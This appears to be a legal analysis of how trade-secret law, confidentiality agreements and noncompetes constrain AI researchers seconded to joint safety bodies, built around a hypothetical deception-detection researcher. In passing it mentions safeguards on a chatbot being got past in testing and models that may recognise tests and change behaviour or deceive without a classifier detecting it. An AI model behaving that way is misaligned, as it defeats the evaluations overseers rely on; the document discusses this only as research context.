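# Trade-secret law, confidentiality agreements and noncompetes as limits on researchers moving between rival AI labs and joint safety bodies

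## The seconded researcher and the rules that apply

In a secondment, an employee works for another organisation for a set period while remaining employed by the first. This raises particular problems in artificial intelligence, where a few rival companies know how to build the most capable ("frontier") models and guard that knowledge closely, but some of them want to share work on safety. A researcher lent to a shared safety organisation brings knowledge that her employer regards as its property, and she works beside people from competing companies. When she returns to her employer some months later, she may know things that belong to those competitors.

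Trade-secret law, confidentiality agreements and a few related rules limit what can pass in each direction. U.S. federal and California rules matter most, since most of the leading American labs have their headquarters in California. Legislators and judges made many of these rules with employees who quit to join a competitor in mind, and much of the difficulty comes from applying them to a seconded researcher, who has not quit.

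### Who employs a borrowed researcher

The home firm is the AI lab that lends the researcher and expects her back. A joint body is an organisation that several rival labs set up or staff for shared work, here on safety.

British employers use secondments routinely. The UK Civil Service defines a secondment as a move between a government department and an outside organisation for an agreed period. A civil servant seconded to an outside organisation remains the department's employee. The original contract of employment stays in force, as the Local Government Association explains in *A guide to the law on secondments* (2020). If a new owner takes over the employee's usual part of the organisation during the secondment, the employee transfers too. The host usually directs the employee's daily work, while the home employer keeps the power to discipline and dismiss them, according to advice on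 overseas secondments in Personnel Today, a British magazine for personnel managers.

California's courts come at the question through an older body of law about lent workers. They call the lender the "general" employer and the borrower the "special" employer, and they ask who has the right to control the work. The Supreme Court of California restated the test in *State of Cal. ex rel. CHP v. Super. Ct* (2015), a case about a tow-truck driver who worked for a private company on a motorway service that the highway patrol supervised. If the lender gives up all control over the worker, the borrower alone answers for harm the worker does on the job. If the two share control, the worker has two employers and both are liable. The court also listed circumstances that count against treating the borrower as an employer:

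- The borrower neither pays the worker nor has the power to dismiss them.
- The worker is skilled and largely controls the details of the job.
- The work lies outside the borrower's usual business.
- The loan is brief.
- The lender supplies the tools.

The court added that when employees of two employers work together on a project of mutual interest, each ordinarily remains the employee of their own employer. That nearly describes a joint body, though a lent AI researcher fits the list only partly. She is highly skilled and her home firm probably still pays her, but safety research is the joint body's usual business, and she may well spend a year there using its computers and taking direction from its managers. Such cases are hard to predict. In *Kowalski v. Shell Oil*, which reached the Supreme Court of California in 1979, a jury found that an injured worker was not Shell's special employee,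 and the trial judge then set the verdict aside, ruling that he was.

These cases establish who is liable when someone is injured, but they settle much less about whose secrets a seconded researcher must keep. That depends largely on the written agreement between the home firm, the joint body and the researcher.

### Why a joint body would want someone who has trained frontier models

Outside testers can learn a lot from a finished model. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body of roughly 100 people, recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the companies train their top models. They can show that a safeguard fails, but without that information it is much harder to work out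 which training step left it weak or whether the next model will have the same weakness.

The gap matters more when the worry is deception. The British institute also studies whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour because of it. If a model does that, its answers are poor evidence of how it will act elsewhere, so a tester wants to know what happened in training and what is going on inside the model. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposes a standards body whose tests could look for signs of deception. Under his proposal, the labs would help design the tests until the body had the skill to write its own and keep them from the labs.

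A joint body could hire such people outright, but they are expensive. The Star reports that the British institute pays at most £145,000 a year below its senior leadership, and that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Hassabis expects that a standards body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract top technical talent. Researchers' knowledge of the frontier also goes out of date after they leave a lab. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the US government could bring in experts during an AI crisis, the people with the most current expertise are those working at the technological frontier, most of them outside government. Secondment deals with both problems because the home firm can keep paying the salary and a new person can arrive each year.

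Labs will not always agree to lend their researchers. The Institute for Law & AI warns that outside organisations may resist lending experts in a crisis, when they most need those experts themselves. The main federal scheme for borrowing staff, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, also excludes for-profit companies. A private joint body would not face that exclusion, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch one by early 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

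Labs have so far been cautious about cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but it focused on models already available to the public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of competition law may explain this limit, and proposes that Congress exempt safety work from that law. Such an exemption would still not permit a researcher to reveal her employer's secrets to a rival lab.

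### The rules and where they come from

Trade-secret law protects information that has economic value because it is not generally known, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It is misappropriation to acquire, disclose or use such information without consent, by improper means or in breach of a duty of secrecy. The law is mainly statutory. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court, and California has its own Uniform Trade Secrets Act.

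A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a person or firm from revealing specified information or using it beyond an agreed purpose. It can cover information that would not qualify as a trade secret.

A noncompete is a contract term that bars a worker from joining or starting a competitor after leaving. State law determines whether it is enforceable. In California, section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code makes nearly all such terms void.

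Inevitable disclosure is a judge-made doctrine. Where it applies, a court may restrict a worker's new job if the worker could not do it without using the old employer's secrets, even if the worker never signed a noncompete.

The duty of loyalty requires employees to act in their employer's interest in job-related matters while they are employed. It too comes mostly from court decisions, although California has put parts of it into its Labor Code.

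An NDA binds only the people and firms that signed it, and they can rewrite it. A trade-secret statute also binds people and firms that did not sign, so a joint body can face a claim from a lab with which it has no agreement. Judge-made doctrines differ from state to state. Under nearly all of these rules, the home firm's consent matters a great deal, because disclosure authorised by the owner is not misappropriation and an employee is not disloyal for carrying out an assignment. A home firm that wants its researcher to speak freely on a subject can give permission in writing.

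A secondment leaves the duty of loyalty in place. In *Techno Lite, Inc. v. Emcod, LLC*, a 2020 California appeal case, employees had promised not to compete with their current employer. Accused of fraud over that promise, they argued that section 16600 made it void. According to Justia's summary, the court disagreed and held that a promise not to compete with an employer while still working there is valid. *Employers May Prohibit California Employees From Competing During Employment* (2020), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains the court's reasoning that section 16600 is meant to keep people free to take lawful work, not to shield current employees who transfer their loyalty to a competitor. According to another firm, AALRR, an employee may prepare to compete on her own time and with her own resources, but she may not use the employer's time, facilities or confidential information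 to build the rival business.

Personnel Today advises that the duty of loyalty continues during a secondment because the employment does. The advice is British, but the same logic holds in California, where the duty also follows the employment. This usually causes no problem for a researcher at a joint body, because her home firm sent her there and wants the work done. But conflicts can arise if she helps a colleague from a rival lab fix that lab's product, or if the joint body asks her to judge her own employer's model, since she might conclude that it should not go on sale. A good secondment agreement sets out in advance what she owes to whom in such cases.

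### What an injunction is

An owner who wins a trade-secret case can recover money, but often wants an injunction first. An injunction is a court order to do something or, more commonly, to stop doing it. Once a secret is out, no payment can make rivals forget it, so both the federal and California statutes allow injunctions against actual or threatened misappropriation. Courts can also use injunctions to enforce an NDA or, where state law permits it, a noncompete.

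Injunctions matter so much to a researcher or a small institute because courts can issue them quickly. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before the other side can reply, initially for up to fourteen days. After a hearing, the judge can replace it with a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the trial ends, possibly years later. To get one, the owner has to show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order serves the public interest. The US Supreme Court set out those four requirements in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* in 2008. A joint body could seriously contest the last requirement, because the public clearly has an interest in the safety of a widely used AI model.

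Anyone who disobeys an injunction can be punished for contempt of court. A federal injunction also binds others who have notice of it and act together with the person it names, so an injunction against one researcher can stop her colleagues from publishing a report they wrote with her.

### Leaving, being lent and coming back

Discussions of AI researchers moving between organisations tend to run three different movements together.

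When a researcher leaves for a rival, her employment ends. Her old employer owns the secrets, her new employer might benefit from them, and the two companies usually have no agreement with each other. Noncompetes and the inevitable disclosure doctrine exist for this situation, which also produces the lawsuits. AI companies increasingly bring trade-secret claims against competitors and former employees, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

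When a lab lends a researcher to a joint body, she has not left the lab, so a promise not to compete after leaving does not yet apply. The lab also doesn't need the doctrine of inevitable disclosure to keep her out of the new post, since it arranged the post and can normally call her back. Trade-secret law and her NDAs do apply, but their effect depends on how much the lab agreed to let her share. The difficulty is that when she shares information with the joint body, she may also be sharing it with people who will return to competing labs.

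When the researcher returns from her secondment, the secrets at risk now belong to the other labs or the joint body, and the company that could profit from them is her own employer, to which she still owes loyalty. A rival lab that wanted to keep her off certain projects would probably have no contract with her, unless the joint body had made her sign one. If it relied on inevitable disclosure instead, the lab would be asking a judge to restrict her in a job she had kept throughout, even though it had never employed her.

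Noncompetes and the inevitable disclosure doctrine apply to secondments only by a strained extension. The trade-secret statutes apply directly, because they cover anyone who wrongly acquires, discloses or uses a secret, whether that person is moving to or from a lab. What an NDA covers depends on its wording.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical case, a researcher in San Francisco works for Lab A on detecting deception in AI models. She trains a small classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, to pick out patterns that tend to accompany deceptive answers. Lab A lends her for twelve months to a safety institute that also has staff from Labs B and C. She stays on Lab A's payroll, but the institute directs her daily work, and she is due back on her old team at the end of the year.

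She carries five items with her:

1. **A published method.** Lab A has described the classifier in a paper that anyone can read.
2. **An unpublished finding.** A particular change in how Lab A trains its models breaks the method. The models still deceive in tests, but the classifier no longer picks it up.
3. **A training-data recipe.** She knows which kinds of text go into Lab A's next model, in what proportions, and how the lab filters them.
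4. **Skill at debugging such methods.** After several years she can usually tell quickly why a classifier of this kind is giving bad results.
5. **A planned release date.** She knows when Lab A intends to launch its next model.

The institute does not need the release date, and it can do most of its work without the recipe. The unpublished finding is more important. If Labs B and C rely on the published method and train their models in a similar way, they may be trusting a detector that does not work. The researcher could warn them in an afternoon, but to explain the warning properly she would have to describe the training change, which Lab A made to get a better model and has never disclosed.

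## What counts as a trade secret and what counts as a researcher's own skill

Whether the researcher may warn Labs B and C depends first on whether her unpublished finding is a trade secret. Apart from any NDA, the law protects only information that meets the statutory definition, and courts do not let an employer own a worker's general skill and knowledge.

### The statutory definitions

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) and California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act both define a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is secret and that is protected by reasonable measures, though they differ in some details.

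Almost any information can qualify as a trade secret. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information, including methods, formulas and program code. California's definition, in the Civil Code's *Section 3426.1* (2023), lists fewer examples but is about as broad.

The information must also have actual or potential economic value that comes from its not being generally known to people who could profit from it. A training technique that every frontier lab already uses is therefore probably not a trade secret, even if none of them has published it.

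Under the DTSA, information is not a trade secret if others could readily ascertain it by proper means. California left this exclusion out of its statutory definition. The state's standard jury instructions, listed in FormsWorkflow's *Misappropriation of Trade Secrets*, make it a defence instead, which the accused has to raise.

The owner's precautions need not be perfect. In *SI Handling Systems, Inc. v. Michael E. Heisley* (1985), a federal appeal in the Third Circuit under Pennsylvania law, a conveyor manufacturer had escorted visitors, locked up sensitive files, stamped its drawings as proprietary and had most employees sign confidentiality agreements. The trial judge found those precautions reasonable. An AI lab that restricts access to its code and training records can probably show similar precautions. But if Lab A sends a researcher to work beside its rivals' staff without any secrecy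 terms, those rivals can argue that Lab A was careless.

### Acquisition, disclosure and use

A person wrongfully acquires a trade secret if they know, or have reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, spying or breach of a duty of secrecy.

Disclosing or using a trade secret is wrongful when the owner has not consented, expressly or by implication, and the person obtained the secret improperly or had reason to know that it came with a duty of secrecy. The duty may be someone else's, so a person who hears a secret from an employee who had no right to reveal it can be liable for using it. A person who learns a secret by accident can also be liable for using it if they realise what it is before materially changing their position.

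The researcher learned Lab A's secrets lawfully, by working there, so her legal risk comes from disclosing or using them. If she describes the training change to the institute without permission, she may misappropriate it by disclosure. A colleague from Lab B who knows she lacked permission and applies the change at Lab B may misappropriate it by use. She could argue that Lab A gave implied consent when it sent her to work on deception. That argument is plausible for a minor detail of the classifier, but much weaker for how Lab A trains its models.

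Both statutes leave competitors free to discover the same thing themselves. If Lab B runs its own experiments and finds that the classifier fails, it is not liable to Lab A. Competitors may also reverse engineer a product they obtained lawfully, working backwards from it to learn how its maker built it. The Third Circuit explained that under Pennsylvania law, a product open to reverse engineering gets no trade-secret protection, even if the defendants actually relied on their memories. The defendants' expert testified that four engineers could reconstruct the conveyor system in 16 to 18 weeks, but the trial judge did not believe him.

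Lab A's finding would be difficult to reverse engineer. Anyone can question a released chatbot, but the classifier uses the model's internal activations, which the chatbot's answers do not reveal. If Lab A let people download the model, outsiders could run the published classifier on it and see it fail, but they still might not learn which change in training caused the failure.

### Where courts draw the line at skill

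Hrdy (2019) reports in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* that courts in all fifty states refuse to treat an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as a trade secret, though no legislature has codified the rule. Hrdy argues that many courts now misapply it by asking only whether people outside the company know the information, or whether the employee knew it before she took the job. Judges originally meant the rule to also let her use things she learned at work that no outsider knows, if she needs them to continue in her profession.

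The Ninth Circuit separated skill from secrets in a dispute over tape recorders, *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company* (1965), an appeal from California. Minnesota Mining, now called 3M, had spent four years developing a recorder with unusually accurate timing. The head of the project left to help found a competitor, which hired many of his technicians and built an equally accurate machine in about fourteen months. Both teams had removed the heavy flywheel used in earlier recorders, made the other moving parts lighter, and used a fast electronic control to correct the motor's speed.

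The court held that 3M could not own this general approach. An expert had testified that a technician asked to achieve such accuracy would adopt it based on well-known principles of physics. But the court protected the detailed specifications of the parts and their relationship to each other, which 3M had worked out only through long trial and error.

In *SI Handling*, the Third Circuit considered a much longer list of claimed secrets. Several senior employees had left the company, which made conveyors, to build a competing system. The court found that eight of the claimed secrets were probably valid, including a method of testing parts, the exact tolerances of some components, a book of design formulas, and cost figures. It rejected the names of decision-makers at General Motors, the prices of alternative suppliers, and the company's "know-how" in systems engineering. An employer could own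 the recorded products of experience, such as a formula or a test procedure, but not the ability that had produced them.

That distinction carries over to AI research fairly well. Lab A may own a set of tests that its staff wrote to catch deceptive answers, but it does not own a researcher's judgement about what makes a good test. Her earlier experience may also matter. Massachusetts courts give weight to expertise an employee had before taking the job, as Bombard and Santeusanio (2018) discuss in *Distinguishing Employees’ “General Skill or Knowledge” From Protectable Trade Secrets*. Under that approach, a researcher who had studied deception detection for years before Lab A hired her would have a stronger claim that her knowledge is her own than one who learned the whole subject there.

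The workers in the recorder and conveyor cases had left their employers, and both courts worried about whether they could find other work. A seconded researcher still has her job, so a judge might feel less need to protect her freedom to use what she learned. The general-skill rule still applies, however, so her ability to diagnose a faulty classifier is not Lab A's secret even while she remains on its payroll.

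### Memory and copied files

Information that a researcher carries only in memory can still be a trade secret. The federal definition covers information "whether or how stored", which is broad enough to include it. The Supreme Court of Washington reached the same result under that state's trade-secret act in *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), where insurance agents had taken client information, some of it only in their heads. In *SI Handling*, one of the departing employees had proposed finishing the basic designs "while they are still fresh in our minds", and the Third Circuit still protected the company's tolerances and formulas.

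Taking a secret by memory is harder to prove than copying files, which usually leaves a record. An owner who suspects that someone remembered a secret may have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a rival's suspiciously fast progress. A researcher may also not know where an idea came from. Murphy (2023), in *Can't Get It out of My Head*, classifies remembered information along a range from deliberate memorisation to mistaking a memory for one's own idea. A researcher could easily make that mistake, and her sincerity might not protect her, because the statutes also cover people who had reason to know where their knowledge came from.

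### Knowledge of what does not work

Negative know-how is knowledge of what does not work, such as failed training runs. It can be as valuable as a success, though companies often document it less well, as Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) points out. IPWatchdog's *How to Change Jobs and Embrace Inefficiency* (2018) gives the example of Thomas Edison's many failed light bulbs. A competitor who learned of those failures could have caught up without paying for the experiments. In the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's statute, the comment on the definition of a trade secret includes lengthy and expensive research that proves a process will not work.

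The main objection is that nobody can unlearn a mistake. IPWatchdog reports one critic's complaint that the law would force employees to feign amnesia and deliberately repeat errors from their last job. In the tape-recorder case, the trial court had ordered the former 3M employees not to use their knowledge "of what not to do". The Ninth Circuit struck out that part of the order because the only practical way to enforce it was to bar them from this kind of development work altogether. It did not decide whether such knowledge could be a trade secret. The Third Circuit went further in *SI Handling*, holding that the company had no proprietary rights over its former employees' knowledge of mistakes to avoid.

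Those opinions are less decisive than they look because they applied the law that preceded California's and Pennsylvania's current statutes. Practising lawyers still describe the law differently. Farella Braun + Martel's *Protecting “What Not to Do” as a Negative Trade Secret* calls such secrets generally protectable in California, though difficult to identify in practice. Pritt, of the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, considers the law unclear, especially in a state that so strongly favours workers' mobility.

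Some scholars want firms to share negative knowledge, meaning what they have learned about what doesn't work. Ferzacca (2020), in *Transforming the Pile of Junk*, argues that protecting it undercuts the general-skill rule, and proposes that rivals working on the same known problem exchange failed research paths by contract. A joint safety body could host such an exchange. Pedraza-Fariña (2017), in *Spill Your Trade Secrets*, would have courts exclude technical negative know-how from protection where technology moves fast, knowledge is spread across many firms and researchers already tend to share. Published AI safety research fits that description reasonably well, but frontier model training fits it poorly because the labs guard it so closely.

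The amnesia objection is also stronger against a ban on use than against a ban on disclosure. A researcher cannot help steering her own work away from an approach she knows is a dead end, but she can withhold the results that show this from her colleagues. Her silence would still do harm if the institute then spent months on that approach.

### A secret made of public parts

A trade secret can consist entirely of publicly available information. In the tape-recorder case, other machines already used the basic mechanical elements, and a 1961 patent disclosed all of them. The Ninth Circuit still protected 3M's particular specifications and the way the parts fitted together. The defendants called these "mere choices of engineering design", but the court replied that 3M had made those choices first and that they had produced a better machine.

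AI labs have many secrets of this kind. A lab might use a published model design, public texts and well-known filters, but which ones it chose, in what proportions and in what order could still be a valuable secret. A researcher could discuss each technique freely, but she might disclose the secret by revealing which ones her lab combines and with what settings.

A company can describe almost any product as a combination of known things. After a competitor succeeds, the company could list whatever the two products have in common and call the list its secret. A loose list of public techniques should not be enough, so the owner has to show that the combination itself was not generally known and that its secrecy had value.

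### Why safety research is hard to classify

Neither statute has a category for safety research. A judge will ask whether the information has economic value because it is secret, regardless of the researcher's purpose in finding it.

A finding about how a model came to deceive may also reveal how its developer trained it. The cause could be the mix of data, the behaviour the developer rewarded, or the order of the training stages. An outsider needs those details to check the finding, but a competitor could use them to build a better model.

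A single technique can also serve both purposes. Suppose Lab A's classifier picks up signs that a model is guessing as well as deceiving. The lab could use it to train a more accurate product, and an improvement to the classifier would then have obvious commercial value, even if the researcher made it purely for safety.

The best argument against treating a warning about a safety flaw as a trade secret is that the warning gets little of its value from secrecy. Lab A does not obviously earn more when Lab B trusts a broken detector. But it might if customers came to see Lab A's models as more trustworthy, and the statutes cover potential as well as actual value. The warning's importance to the public could persuade a judge not to issue an injunction, but it would not stop the information from being a trade secret. A joint body that only tells its members to share "safety research" and keep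 "capabilities research" to themselves therefore leaves the hardest cases undecided.

### Identifying the secret in court

A trade-secret owner that sues must eventually state what its secrets are. Otherwise a lab could accuse a researcher of taking "our training methods" and leave her to guess which methods it meant.

Section 2019.210 of the California Code of Civil Procedure requires a trade secret's owner to identify the secret "with reasonable particularity" before beginning discovery on it. Discovery is the stage at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. The legislature adopted the rule in 1984. Fish & Richardson, a law firm, traces it to the *Diodes* case, in which the court wanted enough detail to separate the secret from general knowledge in the trade and to show the defendant its boundaries.

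Federal claims follow a different timetable, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc* (2025). Quintara, a DNA-sequencing company, sued another only under the DTSA. The trial judge borrowed California's approach, ordered Quintara to itemise its secrets at the start of discovery, and struck out nine of the eleven because their descriptions were too vague. The appeals court reversed. A DTSA plaintiff must still prove that its secret is particular enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the trade, but that is a question of fact, usually decided at trial or on summary judgment, when a judge decides the case without a trial. Until then, the plaintiff can refine its description as discovery proceeds. The court left open whether federal judges must apply California's rule to California claims brought in federal court.

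Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) concludes that the decision gives plaintiffs in California a reason to include a DTSA claim. It means a lab could start demanding documents from a small institute before fully explaining what it thinks the institute took. The trial judge can still limit those demands, and a vague claim can hurt the owner. In the tape-recorder case, 3M claimed protection for every phase of its project and refused an early request for a more realistic list. The Ninth Circuit treated that as a further reason to deny it damages.

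Owners also have a legitimate reason to withhold detail, because a precise description can show a rival what the real secret is. This risk matters a great deal when the defendant employs people from two competing labs.

### Classifying the five items

The published method is not a trade secret, because anyone can read the paper. Lab A may still have secrets in details the paper left out, such as the examples it used to train the classifier. Similarly, 3M had protectable specifications that its patent did not disclose.

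The researcher's skill at debugging belongs to her, because it closely resembles the problem-solving ability that the Third Circuit refused to protect as a trade secret. But if Lab A has compiled its staff's experience into an internal troubleshooting guide, the guide may be a trade secret, and she should not reproduce it from memory.

The training-data recipe is the clearest trade secret of the five. Even if every text in it is public, the proportions and filters form a combination that rivals would value. Lab A cannot keep everything about its data secret, because a California law requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. Chambers reports that when xAI challenged the law, a federal judge accepted that datasets and details about them could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its own too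 abstract. Lab A would have a stronger claim if it described its exact proportions and filtering steps, which a high-level summary need not include.

The planned release date is probably a trade secret until Lab A announces it. A competitor that knew the date could time its own launch to draw attention away. Lab A's claim would be weaker if it had already told customers or suppliers the date without asking them to keep it confidential. The Third Circuit refused to protect information that outsiders already held and did not treat as secret.

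The unpublished finding may be a trade secret, depending on how much of it she reveals. The training change is very likely a secret, since Lab A has kept it to itself and would lose an advantage if Labs B and C copied it. But the advice to retest a classifier after any change in training is ordinary good practice, and no lab could own it.

The hard case between those two is the fact that this published method stops working after a certain kind of training. Lab A's best argument is that this is a specific experimental result that it paid for and kept secret, and that the drafters of the Uniform Act clearly meant to cover research showing that something does not work. The researcher's best argument is that this is a known mistake of the sort that *SI Handling* treated as part of employees' own knowledge, and that keeping it secret is worth little to Lab A. Lab A probably has the stronger argument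 if she names the kind of training, because a competent rival could work back from that to the change itself. If she says only that the classifier can fail without any outward sign, her position is much stronger, though Labs B and C would then have to find the cause themselves.

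## What confidentiality agreements add to trade-secret law

The researcher's most cautious warning, that the classifier can fail without any outward sign, may reveal no trade secret, but she may still have promised Lab A not to give it. AI labs have new staff sign confidentiality agreements, which usually cover much more than the trade-secret statutes do.

### Suing on a promise

A firm that sues on an NDA mainly has to show that the information falls within the contract's definition of confidential information and that the other side revealed it or used it in a way the contract forbids. The firm does not have to prove that the information is a trade secret. A contract can also forbid conduct that trade-secret law allows. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, bar customers from reverse engineering its services.

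An NDA is little help once information reaches someone who never signed it. In August 2025 the AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, for allegedly copying its files just before he resigned. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) includes claims for both breach of his employee agreement and misappropriation of trade secrets. OpenAI had not signed Li's agreement, so xAI could not sue OpenAI for breach. xAI sued OpenAI separately under trade-secret law, but a federal judge dismissed that suit in June 2026, according to *Apple v. OpenAI* (2026), the law firm MBHB's commentary on a later case. The judge found too little to suggest that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that Li had disclosed secrets to it.

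The remedies differ too. Contract damages approximate what the injured party would have gained if the other had kept the promise (Written Description, *The Trade Secret-Contract Interface*, 2018). Under the DTSA, a court can also make the defendant pay over its own gains and, if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, award extra damages of up to twice the original amount. A company can also use an NDA to try to make an injunction easier to get. xAI's employees agree in advance that any breach, even a threatened one, causes irreparable injury, and that xAI need not post a bond, the security that courts normally require in case an injunction turns out to be wrong. Judges do not have to accept such terms. In Li's case, the court granted, with some changes, xAI's request to stop acts that would breach his agreement (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting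 Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*).

NDAs also help owners win under the statutes. According to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, xAI attached several employees' agreements to its amended complaint to show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep its secrets. Lab A's agreement with its researcher would serve the same purpose, though the evidence would be stronger if the institute and the other labs had also signed agreements.

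### The usual clauses

The definition of confidential information matters most because the agreement's duties depend on it. The agreement Li signed covers "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to xAI. It lists trade secrets, source code, ideas, techniques and know-how, plus any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. That last item would probably cover most negative know-how, even if a court decided it was not a trade secret. Under similar wording, Lab A could argue that even the cautious warning is confidential, because a rival that repaired its detector would be a stronger competitor.

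NDAs between companies tend to define confidential information more narrowly. Some cover only what the owner has marked as confidential. Anthropic's school terms also cover what the recipient would reasonably understand to be confidential, which protects unmarked information such as remarks in a meeting.

Another clause limits what the recipient may do with the information. xAI's staff may use or disclose it only if their work requires this or an officer of the company expressly authorises it. If Lab A sends a researcher on secondment to the institute to work on deception, telling the institute what she knows about deception is arguably part of her work. But the same argument could cover the training-data recipe, which Lab A surely did not mean to share. Written authorisation from an officer, listing the subjects she may discuss, would set clearer limits than her job description. In agreements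 between companies, the clause usually names a permitted purpose, such as testing a model's safety. A recipient that used the information to improve its own product would then break the contract even if it never disclosed the information to anyone else.

An employee's duty of confidentiality usually continues after the job ends, and xAI's employees owe it "during and after" their employment. Agreements between companies are often shorter, commonly two to five years, with a longer term for trade secrets. An owner that lets the duty on a trade secret expire risks losing the secret, because a court may decide that the owner stopped taking reasonable steps to protect it. A few years is probably enough for much of what an AI lab knows, since its training methods soon become obsolete.

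When xAI's staff leave, they must return all documents, notes and devices. If they have company information on a personal system, they must give xAI a copy, delete their own, and let xAI check that they did. They must also sign a certificate. Li signed his on August 1, 2025, a week after the day xAI says he copied its files. That was too late to prevent the alleged copying, but it gave xAI another breach-of-contract claim. These duties begin when employment ends, and a seconded researcher is still employed by her lab. Unless the secondment agreement sets its own dates, she could spend a year working among rivals with her lab's files on her laptop.

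NDAs also list what they do not cover. OpenAgreements' template *Employee IP and Inventions Assignment Agreement* excludes information that becomes public without the employee's breach and information she lawfully receives without a duty of confidence. Companies usually also exclude what the recipient already knew or developed independently. The recipient often has to prove with dated records that an exception applies. If a scientist at Lab B had already begun to suspect a problem with the classifier, Lab B's right to keep working on the problem could depend on her notes from before the secondment.

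### Residuals clauses

A residuals clause lets a recipient of confidential information use whatever its staff retain in unaided memory. It deals with an old difficulty, that people cannot unlearn what they know when they change jobs. *Similar Secrets*, a law journal article, illustrates this with a judge's question about whether an engineer should have a frontal lobotomy before starting the next job. The judge asked it in a 2017 lawsuit over self-driving cars between Uber and Waymo, a sister company of Google.

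Recipients like residuals clauses because their staff can return to ordinary work without fear of a lawsuit over every idea, but the clauses are dangerous for the owner. Under a broad one, an engineer who heard the training-data recipe in a meeting could return to Lab B and use the proportions she remembered, as long as she had taken no notes. Careful drafters exclude anything the recipient memorised on purpose and state that the clause grants no licence to patents or copyrights. They may also let the recipient use a remembered idea but not reveal its source.

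Such limits are hard to enforce, since nobody else can tell whether an engineer deliberately memorised a number or simply remembered it. If a joint body used a broad clause, labs would hesitate to send anyone who knows much, but without one, returning researchers would risk claims over things they cannot forget. A clause limited to named safety topics would give returning staff some protection without putting a lab's training recipes at risk.

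### Who owns an invention

Lab employees usually assign their inventions to the lab in the same document. Under section 2870 of California's Labor Code, an employer cannot claim an invention that an employee developed entirely on her own time, without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. The exceptions are inventions that relate to the employer's business or to its actual or clearly anticipated research, and inventions that result from the employee's work for the employer. The employee has to prove that the section protects her. Since a frontier lab does research on almost every part of AI, a researcher's weekend project in the field will often belong to her employer.

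An employee agreement that CapEdge reproduces from a company's stock-market filing covers inventions that predate the job. New staff list any earlier inventions they want to keep out of the assignment, and leaving the list empty counts as a promise that they have none. If they later build a listed invention into a company product, the company gets a permanent free licence to it.

If the researcher improves the classifier during her year at the institute, Lab A could claim the improvement unless the secondment agreement gives it to the institute. Section 2870 would not help her, because she would have done the work in paid hours and it relates to Lab A's research. If the institute also had her sign its own assignment on her first day, both organisations would have a claim.

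In a very similar case, a Stanford University researcher who had agreed to assign his inventions to Stanford went to Cetus, a biotechnology company, to learn a technique for copying DNA. In Stanford's form he had promised to assign his rights in the future, but in the visitor's agreement that Cetus had him sign, he assigned them immediately. A federal appeals court held that the immediate assignment took priority. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected Stanford's argument that it owned the rights anyway because the research was federally funded. A lab that lends staff should therefore read what the host asks them to sign.

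### When secrecy becomes a ban on working

A California court can refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause so broad that it keeps people from working in their field. The leading example is *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020).

TGS traded shares by computer, using statistical arbitrage. Richard Brown joined in 2005 and signed an agreement with a two-year noncompete and several confidentiality clauses. TGS dismissed him without cause in 2016, and he rejected its proposed separation agreement, according to Global Arbitration News' *California Appellate Court Overturns Arbitration Award* (2021). Brown then asked a court to send the dispute to arbitration, and attached information about TGS's profits and bonuses to his request. The arbitrator found that this breached the confidentiality clauses, according to Littler's *Rare Occurrence California Court Overturns Arbitrator's Award*. The arbitrator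 awarded TGS more than $2 million, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Quant Firm Employee’s Noncompete Suit Revived in California* (2020) reports.

The California Court of Appeal threw out the award. The contract defined confidential information to include anything used in, usable in or related to the firm's business. This covered nearly everything a trader needs to know, and the duty never ended. If Brown obeyed it, he could never again work in statistical arbitrage or anywhere else in securities. The court called the clauses a "de facto noncompete provision" and held them void under section 16600, California's ban on noncompetes. They were harsher than the agreement's explicit noncompete, which would have expired after two years. Anderson and Edelson, in *California Court Strikes Down Overbroad Confidentiality Agreement as a de facto Non-Compete*, note that TGS did not defend the breadth of its definition.

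Courts rarely correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes, but the judges intervened here because an arbitrator has no power to enforce a contract that violates a worker's statutory right to practise a profession.

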